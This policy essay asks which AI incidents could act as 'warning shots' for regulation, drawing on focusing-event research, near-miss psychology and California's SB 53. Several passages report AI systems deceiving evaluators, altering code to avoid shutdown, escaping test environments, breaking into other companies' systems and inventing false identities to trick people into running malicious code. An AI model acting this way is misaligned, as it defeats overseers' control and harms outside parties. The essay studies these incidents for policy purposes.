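- **Likely:** it could plausibly happen, given what people know about AI.
- **Timely:** it happens while governments can still prevent the larger danger.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression on people.
- **Sudden:** the harm arrives quickly enough for people to experience it as one event.
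- **Unexpected:** it surprises the people it needs to persuade.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- **Backlash:** it turns people against further AI development.
- **Response ready:** a workable proposal already exists and has well-placed supporters.

Some of these conditions resemble Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and the last is Kingdon's point about having a proposal ready. The backlash condition matters more for AI than for oil, because an AI-assisted attack may well convince people that the country needs more AI, while an oil spill has no comparable effect.

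The condition that an event be unexpected seems too strict. A warning shot would need to be unexpected if it had to change what people believe, but Culpepper and Lee argue that scandals partly work by rousing views people already hold. Many Americans already distrust the industry. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Even an incident people expected could confirm this distrust and make them angry enough to vote on it.

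The table applies the eight conditions to four possible incidents. The ratings are rough judgements, and some would change with the details.

| Condition | Pandemic made with AI help | Attack on power or water | Agent outside its developer's control | Sudden job losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Timely | Uncertain | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Visceral | Yes | If it lasts for days | If people get hurt | Yes |
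| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful | Uncertain | No |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Uncertain | Yes | Uncertain |
| Backlash | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Response ready | Partly | Partly | Yes | Doubtful |

**A pandemic made with AI help** could kill more people than the other three combined, yet it might do little for AI regulation. Investigators would first have to show that someone had made the pathogen, and then that AI had been important in making it. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, which killed some 15 million people or more. The outbreak would also overwhelm governments, which would probably use AI to look for treatments, so much of the new money might go to AI companies.

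A foiled plot could have more political effect than a pandemic of unknown origin. If police arrested someone before anyone fell ill and found records of an AI model helping, the model's role would not be in doubt. Congress could then consider a rule about that kind of help while it still had time to act.

**An attack on power or water** would be easier to notice than to blame on AI. In 2015 hackers cut electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, but only for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol across the south-eastern United States, and the federal government then imposed its first compulsory cybersecurity rules on pipeline operators.

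Those rules applied to the company that was attacked, and an attack carried out with AI could easily have the same result. At the conference Bracy covered, Gill Whitehead called infrastructure failures probably the "least emotive" of the three kinds of shock the panel discussed. She thought people might lose trust in banks and governments rather than in AI.

**An agent acting outside its developer's control** comes closest to meeting all eight conditions. The breaches of July 2026 were a small example, and several bills already address them. People would probably blame the developer, as they did in July, but only if they heard about the incident.

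An AI disaster may also unfold too gradually to shift the political balance. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a security think tank, argues that people would probably lose control of AI gradually. Models in research settings already deceive evaluators and alter code to avoid being shut down. Similar behaviour has appeared in some products, where people often dismiss it as "glitches". People who have read about many small incidents may not see the next one as a turning point, even if it is much more serious.

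A developer would also have reason to present an escape as one model's fault. In experiments published in 1991, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that television reports about individual cases tended to make viewers blame individuals, while reports about wider trends tended to make them blame society or government. Having a single culprit to blame may help a narrow rule pass, but people must see a problem with the whole industry for a licensing regime to pass.

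**Sudden job losses** would give far more people a strong personal reason to act. A worker who loses her salary has much more at stake than Olson's buyer with $20 to gain, and may belong to a union that can organise on her behalf. Job losses would not surprise many Americans. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which 63 per cent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs.

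Layoffs can also come from a recession or high interest rates, so economists might argue for years about how many were due to AI. The obvious remedies would be unemployment benefits, taxes on automation or limits on replacing workers, none of which requires a company to test whether its models are dangerous. Workers might support a halt to AI to protect their jobs, but generous benefits could satisfy them without one.

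### The outages of November 2026

A week of computer failures in November 2026 showed how hard it is to tell whether AI caused an event. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide.

ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the FAA's outage occurred when work to replace old copper wire with fibre optic cable at a site in Arkansas flooded its network with data and overwhelmed an older system. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that the outages were separate and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack".

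AI may still have contributed indirectly. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that organisations were rushing to repair security flaws that AI had found, and a rushed repair can break the system it is meant to protect. Clayton attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such repairs, while Microsoft said its failure did not stem from AI. Replacing a copper cable is not a security repair, so rushed repairs do not seem to explain the grounding of flights, which most people would have noticed first.

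Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had "fully explained anything". Even if the explanations are complete, it is hard to say who should be held responsible for an outage of this kind. An AI company might have built the model that found the flaw, but the flaw already existed, and another company wrote the faulty repair.

Many voters did not believe the official account. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* found that 46 per cent of 1,050 likely voters thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28 per cent thought they were a coincidence and 26 per cent were unsure. The survey began on the day Clayton testified. Neither of the reported explanations covered the possibility that a rush to repair old software could have caused several outages without any attack.

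The eight conditions require only that people believe AI caused an event. That belief may be enough for a few days, but it is a poor basis for a law. People who suspected an attack had reason to want better defences against hackers rather than licensing for AI models. Campaigners who blamed AI for the outages would also have risked looking foolish when the companies published their findings, and voters might then have been slower to believe them about a real AI disaster. Waiting for proof is also risky, because an investigation can easily outlast the public's interest.

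### How an incident can bring more AI

A government can respond to an AI-assisted attack by buying AI to defend against the next one. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had misused Claude, it argued that the abilities that made the model useful to attackers also made it important for defence. This is a reasonable argument, since a hospital is safer if it finds its own security flaws before criminals do. But it means that an AI company can gain customers from an attack, whereas Union Oil could not use the Santa Barbara oil spill to sell more oil.

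If attacks keep succeeding despite the spending, people may eventually doubt that better AI is the solution. That would probably take several serious attacks.

Rivalry with another country can have a similar effect. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. The launch was sudden, it surprised the American public, and nobody doubted who was responsible. It hurt no one, but it suggested that Soviet rockets might soon be able to carry nuclear weapons to the United States. Americans feared falling behind in rocketry and wanted more of it. Within a year Congress had created the space agency NASA and approved money for science education, and the Defense Department had set up a new agency for advanced research.

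AI has had a smaller event of this kind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that competed with leading American ones. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that within days the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment".

Fear of losing ground to China was still influential in September 2026, after the breaches and the researchers' warnings. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, Qi (2026) cites a Reuters report that House Speaker Mike Johnson had ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 69 per cent of registered voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI. TechNet represents technology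 companies and opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, so it had an interest in that result.

The nationality of the model's developer may matter as much as the damage. If a Chinese model shut down an American power grid, many senators would want American companies to move faster, but they would have more reason to want controls on an American company whose model caused the same blackout by accident. But rivalry does not always prevent restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments.

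### Whether the idea is circular

Some critics say the idea of a "warning shot" is circular. If an event counts as a warning shot only when it persuades people, then warning shots persuade people by definition. The same near miss can also support opposite conclusions. When an AI agent escapes without hurting anyone, one person may conclude that the next escape could be a disaster, while another concludes that escapes are harmless.

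In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some early users. Some researchers saw this as a sign that companies were releasing systems they did not understand. Many other people found it funny. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. When companies keep fixing small faults and nothing terrible follows, people can get used to the faults and take more risks.

Defining a warning shot as an event that *could* persuade people removes the circularity, just as Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events. Researchers can then rate an incident on the other conditions first and see later whether it led to a law. They would have to leave out backlash, because it already describes how people react. But the critics are right that someone has to explain what an event means, and one that makes the danger obvious to everybody may not happen for a very long time.

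Supporters of regulation can make up for some of what an event lacks by agreeing in advance on what would count as serious. Researchers at IST propose five levels of severity for loss of control, with the main break between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, people can still intervene and correct the problem, while at level 4 they may be losing that ability and the system may be hiding what it does. If legislators had accepted such a scale before an incident, a company would find it harder to call a level 4 event a glitch. Rules on keeping records and reporting incidents would help for the same reason.

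They can also prepare people to explain what happened. Knowledgeable people can make an abstract danger seem real, particularly when they give up a well-paid job to warn about it. Warnings from insiders at Anthropic alarmed members of Congress in September 2026, although nobody had died (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and Soares co-wrote the book. The result shows that an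 interested audience can change its mind in an evening, but it is weak evidence about voters in general.

Opinion can also shift without any single event. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares Swiss surveys from before and after the spread of tools such as ChatGPT. People became less willing to accept AI and wanted more human control, and the study suggests that news about these tools' errors and biases contributed.

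Credible messengers are not enough to shift the political balance either. After the warnings of September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace or for regulation, but ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry. The warnings also did not settle the senators' dispute over who would test the models.

### Which features matter more than the number of deaths

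A simple calculation suggests why more deaths may add little once an incident is already front-page news. An incident leads to restraint only if several things happen in turn:

*chance of a law = chance that people notice × chance that they blame AI × chance that they want restraint × chance that legislators then pass a law*

Suppose the chances of the four steps are 80, 50, 40 and 30 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of a law is then 4.8 per cent. If twice as many people die and the chance of notice rises to 90 per cent, the chance of a law rises only to 5.4 per cent. If instead investigators quickly trace the harm to an AI model, and the chance of blame rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of a law rises from the original 4.8 per cent to 8.6 per cent. A ready bill that doubles the last of the four chances, with the others unchanged, raises it to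 9.6 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and the steps affect one another. More deaths would bring a more thorough investigation and put more pressure on legislators. Luca and colleagues found that each additional death in a mass shooting led to slightly more gun bills, so the number of deaths does have some effect. But other features probably matter more for AI:

1. **Clear blame on a domestic developer within weeks.** Past cases cannot show how much this matters, because journalists could name a company after nearly all of them. AI incidents will often lack such a company, which is why this feature comes first.
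2. **A ready proposal that fits the harm and has enough votes.** This has the best support from past cases, although many ready proposals still failed.
3. **Evidence that the company knew of the danger.** It makes the company's allies less willing to defend it, as the Goldman emails did.
4. **Victims who did not choose the risk.** Children and hospital patients are the obvious examples. This is the least certain of the four, since stories about victims had little effect in Culpepper and Lee's experiments.

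Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and disables equipment in several hospitals, killing thirty patients. Within a month, investigators publish records showing that staff had seen the same behaviour before. A narrow rule on testing or on AI in hospitals would probably pass somewhere in the United States within eighteen months. A federal licensing law might have about a one in four chance of passing in that time, given that President Trump could veto it. A halt to frontier development seems much less likely, perhaps one in fifty.

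Even a pandemic that killed a million people might have only a one in ten chance of producing a licensing law if its origin were disputed. All these figures are guesses, and someone could reasonably double or halve them. They rest mainly on thirteen cases from other industries and from AI's first few years, none of which involved an AI incident with many deaths.

The estimate is least reliable for a very large disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, Congress took airport security screening away from private contractors in less than ten weeks. A disaster of that size might make legislators accept measures on AI that they would refuse after thirty deaths, but it could just as easily lead them to spend more on AI for defence.

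## Whether catastrophic risks leave time to learn from disasters

Thalidomide, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the attacks of September 2001 all left the public able to demand new laws and Congress able to pass them. Some researchers fear that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people, and no legislature could correct that afterwards. People could learn about such a danger only from earlier, smaller events.

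### Wildavsky and Bostrom on trial and error

In *Trial Without Error* (1979), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer mainly by making mistakes and correcting them. He was writing four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, when critics of nuclear power wanted guarantees against any further error. Wildavsky replied that engineers find out what is wrong with a technology when its early versions fail, so a rule against failure would also stop them from learning. He thought such a rule would have blocked the steam engine. Proving that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because there are endless possible harms to rule out, and money spent on unlikely ones can't be used when something unexpected happens.

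Wildavsky called preventing harm "anticipation" and the ability to recover from it "resilience". He wanted people to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they occurred.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that learning from disasters fails when a single error is irreversible. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) points out that our attitudes to danger come from epidemics, wars and accidents such as Chernobyl, which left survivors who could learn from them. Nobody can learn from extinction, so governments would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it had hurt anyone.

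Wildavsky and Weiner had already allowed for something close to this in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), where they wrote that if the slightest error could cause a catastrophe, we would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". The disagreement is more about how readily to believe that a danger is irreversible. Wildavsky warned that without experience "only theory is left", and theorists can imagine far more disasters than will ever happen.

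In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) accepts part of this. He writes that few institutions can get their precautions right the first time, that bad precautions might increase the total risk, and that politicians could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or restrictions on civil liberties. He also describes a collective action problem larger than any of Olson's. Most of the people who would benefit from avoiding extinction have not been born, so they cannot vote, sue or hire a lobbyist.

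### What has to happen before the catastrophe

For smaller disasters to protect people from an irreversible one, four things have to happen:

- Smaller failures occur that have the same underlying cause as the catastrophe.
- They occur early enough for governments to act.
- People notice them and understand what caused them.
- Effective rules follow, and take effect before the catastrophe.

American drug law once met all four conditions. The safety rule adopted after the elixir deaths later allowed Frances Kelsey to hold up thalidomide. The two drugs were chemically unrelated, but in both cases a company was ready to sell a medicine without checking for the harm it caused. The teenage deaths linked to chatbots are less useful for learning about loss of control, because those chatbots were not escaping human control. The breaches of July 2026, in which agents broke into other companies' systems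 during a test, are more relevant because such agents might do something much worse once they are more capable.

A simple model shows why timing matters. Suppose that incidents people notice arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* per year, and that the catastrophe arrives at a rate of *c* per year. After an incident, effective rules take *L* years. The chance that an incident comes before the catastrophe is *a*/(*a* + *c*), and the chance that the catastrophe does not happen during the next *L* years is e^(−*cL*). Multiplying them gives:

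*chance that an incident and its rules come first = a/(a + c) × e^(−cL)*

The table works this out for two sets of invented numbers.

| | Favourable numbers | Unfavourable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed incidents per year (*a*) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rate of catastrophe per year (*c*) | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Years until rules take effect (*L*) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Chance that an incident comes first | 91% | 25% |
| Chance of no catastrophe while people wait for rules | 93% | 41% |
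| Chance that the rules come first | 84% | 10% |

Nobody knows the real rates, but three years is a realistic wait for rules. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months to pass, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, for a total of almost three years.

With the unfavourable numbers, faster lawmaking helps only a little. Even if rules took effect on the day of the incident, the chance of having them before a catastrophe would be 25 per cent, because the catastrophe usually comes before any incident that people notice. Lowering the rate of catastrophe alone, from 0.3 to 0.05, would raise the chance from 10 to 57 per cent. This is a reason to slow the development of the most capable models, although slower development might also make the smaller incidents rarer.

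The formula assumes that every incident leads to effective rules, but the cases in other industries show otherwise. If only one noticed incident in ten leads to effective rules, useful incidents are a tenth as frequent, and the favourable result falls from 84 to 46 per cent.

It also assumes that incidents and the catastrophe are independent and that their rates stay constant. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, because the same advance in a model's abilities could cause a small escape and a disastrous one within weeks. Other errors may make the result too pessimistic. An incident may frighten companies into taking more care long before a law passes, which would lower the rate of catastrophe. Today's models may also be incapable of causing an irreversible disaster. If the danger does not begin for another three years, incidents in the meantime still count, which raises the unfavourable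 result from 10 to 25 per cent.

### Why people find near misses reassuring

Many of the incidents before a catastrophe would probably be near misses, and people do not learn from these as readily as one might hope. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this with business students, NASA staff and people who worked for space contractors. Everyone read about a project manager who was short of time before launching an uncrewed spacecraft. He skipped a review by colleagues and did not investigate a possible design flaw. Participants then read one of three endings:

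- **Success:** the spacecraft worked.
- **Near miss:** the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of where the Sun happened to be.
- **Failure:** the flaw caused the same problem, and the Sun's position meant that the spacecraft was lost.

The manager's decisions were identical in all three versions. Participants rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure.

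In another of their experiments, people drove a simulated rover on Mars and had to decide whether to continue through a likely sandstorm. All of them knew that a severe storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those who also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Driving on was not necessarily foolish, since several safe trips are some evidence that storms are less dangerous than the forecast suggests. But the participants said they still believed the 40 per cent figure, and they had simply become more comfortable with it.

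The way people describe a near miss also matters. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman explains that the three researchers distinguish "resilient" near misses, in which good precautions seem to have prevented the accident, from "vulnerable" ones, in which luck did. Stories of resilient near misses make people take fewer precautions, while stories of vulnerable ones leave people about as cautious as those who have heard of no near miss.

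The Hugging Face breach fits both stories. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, which suggests resilience, but only after the agents had taken more than 17,000 actions, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents were responsible. These details come from *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion article in the Oman Observer by Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025. She thinks the summer's incidents are easy to dismiss because none of them did serious harm.

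Some of the evidence on near misses is encouraging. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites several studies in which farmers became more careful after a near miss, and others in which they took more risks. Even the encouraging findings may not apply to voters, because the farmers were in danger themselves, whereas most voters will only read about an AI agent's escape.

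Warnings can also be less effective when they come after people have already taken a risk safely, as in experiments described in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*. More than a billion people now use AI, most with no obvious harm to themselves, and that daily experience may make them less receptive to warnings about catastrophe.

### Why a good safety record can mislead

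When rare events cause most of the damage, past losses usually make a danger look smaller than it is. Suppose accidents with some technology kill 100 people in an ordinary year, but about once every 200 years an accident kills a million. The long-run average is 5,100 deaths a year. A 20-year record has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the large accident, and anyone relying on a record that missed it would estimate 100 deaths a year, roughly a fiftieth of the true figure. Similarly, a few events account for much of the total deaths in wars and pandemics.

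The record for advanced AI is far shorter. The chance of going four years without a catastrophe would be 82 per cent at the favourable rate of 0.05 a year, and 30 per cent at the unfavourable rate of 0.3. Four such years are therefore mildly reassuring, but they do not rule out the higher rate. The fact that humans have not gone extinct is even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because people can only observe a history in which humanity has survived.

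This reasoning can justify too much, as Wildavsky would have pointed out, since any technology might someday cause a disaster. A clean record does not rule out a hidden danger, but it is not evidence of one either, so people who believe in a particular danger still have to explain how it would happen.

### The case for expecting visible failures

Many researchers expect AI to fail in small ways before it fails in large ones, whereas early writers on AI risk often imagined a system that would behave well until it was strong enough to take over. Models have turned out to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so a model might attempt an escape that it was not competent to complete. Companies also replace and retrain their models often, so a model with aims of its own might expect to lose them in the next round of training and make a clumsy attempt now instead of waiting.

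Events in 2026 gave this view some support. KQED reports that OpenAI disclosed, a day before it announced the Hugging Face breach, that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Easterly describes an Anthropic agent that invented false identities to try to trick a person into running malicious code. People noticed all of these failures, and the models involved were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

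But we know only about the failures that somebody detected. A model that is better at hiding its behaviour would produce fewer visible incidents, so warnings might become rarer as the danger grew. Companies also fix the faults they find, but a fix might remove the clumsy behaviour without removing its cause.

The Cuban missile crisis is an example of governments learning from a near miss. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two countries came close to war. Bostrom cites a report that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". In August they signed a treaty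 with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The Cuban missile crisis met conditions that an AI near miss might not. Kennedy and Khrushchev had lived through the danger and could hardly think their precautions had worked well. They also controlled the weapons, so they did not have to overcome an industry that owned them. Diplomats had been negotiating a nuclear test ban since 1958, partly because people feared radioactive fallout, so a proposal was ready.

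Even so, the two governments learned only part of the lesson. They kept testing weapons underground, and the Soviet arsenal grew until the 1980s. Americans also lacked some of the evidence. During the crisis, their navy tried to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and they did not learn until decades later that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

### COVID-19 and the limits of a real disaster

COVID-19 was a disaster rather than a near miss, and almost everyone alive experienced it. Yet governments have done much less to prepare for the next pandemic than the losses would justify. They could do more to stockpile protective equipment, monitor waste water for new viruses, plan how to distribute vaccines and clean the air in public buildings.

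In September 2021 the White House proposed a pandemic preparedness programme of about $65 billion over seven to ten years, but Congress never approved anything close to it. The World Bank set up a fund to help poorer countries prepare, which started with roughly $2 billion in total. Experts had estimated that these countries needed more than $10 billion a year in extra international support. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left the most disputed part, on sharing virus samples and the vaccines made from them, for later negotiation.

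The public also drew opposite lessons from the pandemic. By late 2021 more than half of American states had passed laws limiting the emergency powers of health officials, much as some states loosened gun laws after mass shootings. Many people remembered the restrictions as well as the deaths, and some thought the restrictions were worse.

Scientists learned a great deal from the pandemic, particularly about how to make vaccines quickly. But if 15 million deaths did not persuade governments to spend heavily on preventing the next pandemic, a few AI near misses may not persuade them to spend money on preventing a kind of disaster they have never seen.

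### Reporting incidents before they cause harm

Airlines can learn from near misses, without waiting for a crash, because pilots report them. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's. The crash led to a confidential system for reporting such incidents, which NASA has run since 1976 and which gives pilots who report promptly some protection from penalties.

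California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also requires reports, but mostly after harm has occurred. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
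- a developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury; and
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring.

Thieves could therefore copy a model's weights, and the developer would not have to report it until somebody got hurt. The developer might have no way of knowing about the harm, since it would happen outside its own systems. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) find that only the law's item on deception can require a report without confirmed harm. They would also require immediate reports of stolen weights, loss of control and help with biological or similar weapons, much as international health rules require a report of even a single case of smallpox. The law also treats each incident separately, so a hundred small failures with the same cause might never count as a reportable event. European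 financial rules already require banks to count related computer failures together.

Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria on ten incidents, and the results suggest that good criteria are hard to write. They describe an alleged plot involving the poison ricin as a near miss, but their criteria would have prompted no international response to it.

The Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to tell the state about it, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody was hurt, and the reporting duty covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The public relied for information about the breach on OpenAI and on outside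 investigators, who had agreed not to examine whether the company acted properly on what it knew.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state already receives some information earlier, because large developers must send it summaries, by default every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

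Companies report incidents more openly when they have little to fear from doing so, but scandals create public pressure by giving people a company to blame. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on AI incidents from January 2027, with the companies' names removed. That should encourage honest reports, but an anonymous summary is unlikely to make voters angry. Confidential reports help in aviation because regulators have the power to ground aircraft. The California office can learn from a report that a model is dangerous, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop anyone from using that model.

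Easterly suggests a council that meets weekly, in which AI companies and security officials would review near misses. The council would send a classified assessment to one White House official with authority to order more testing. It would not require a new law, so it could start quickly, but a president could end or ignore it.

### Whistleblowers, ready bills and laws passed in advance

Employees may know about a danger before any incident occurs. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It covers disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over the problem. It does not list journalists, although newspapers turned Frances Haugen's documents into a scandal. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell,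 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The final text covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who came across a serious problem might not be protected.

Drafting a bill in advance shortens the wait for rules. With the unfavourable numbers, cutting the wait from three years to one raises the chance of the rules coming first from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. Drafting would help more if legislators also tested the proposal in the years before a disaster, which Romano thought Congress had failed to do before Sarbanes-Oxley. They could also pass a law that takes effect only after an agreed event, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights. Companies might resist such a law less than they would resist immediate restrictions, because they could hope that the event would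 never happen, but if it did, they would have a reason to argue that it had not.

The surest way to avoid depending on a disaster is to pass the law before one happens. California, New York and Illinois have done this for frontier AI models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, so legislatures can evidently act on a catastrophic risk that has not yet killed anyone.

But reformers got much less than they wanted. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 too, giving up safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for managing catastrophic risks. Developers only had to explain whether and how they managed them. This is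 roughly what Olson would predict for a law passed without public anger. Still, the law gave California a reporting system it could amend when the July breaches revealed gaps.
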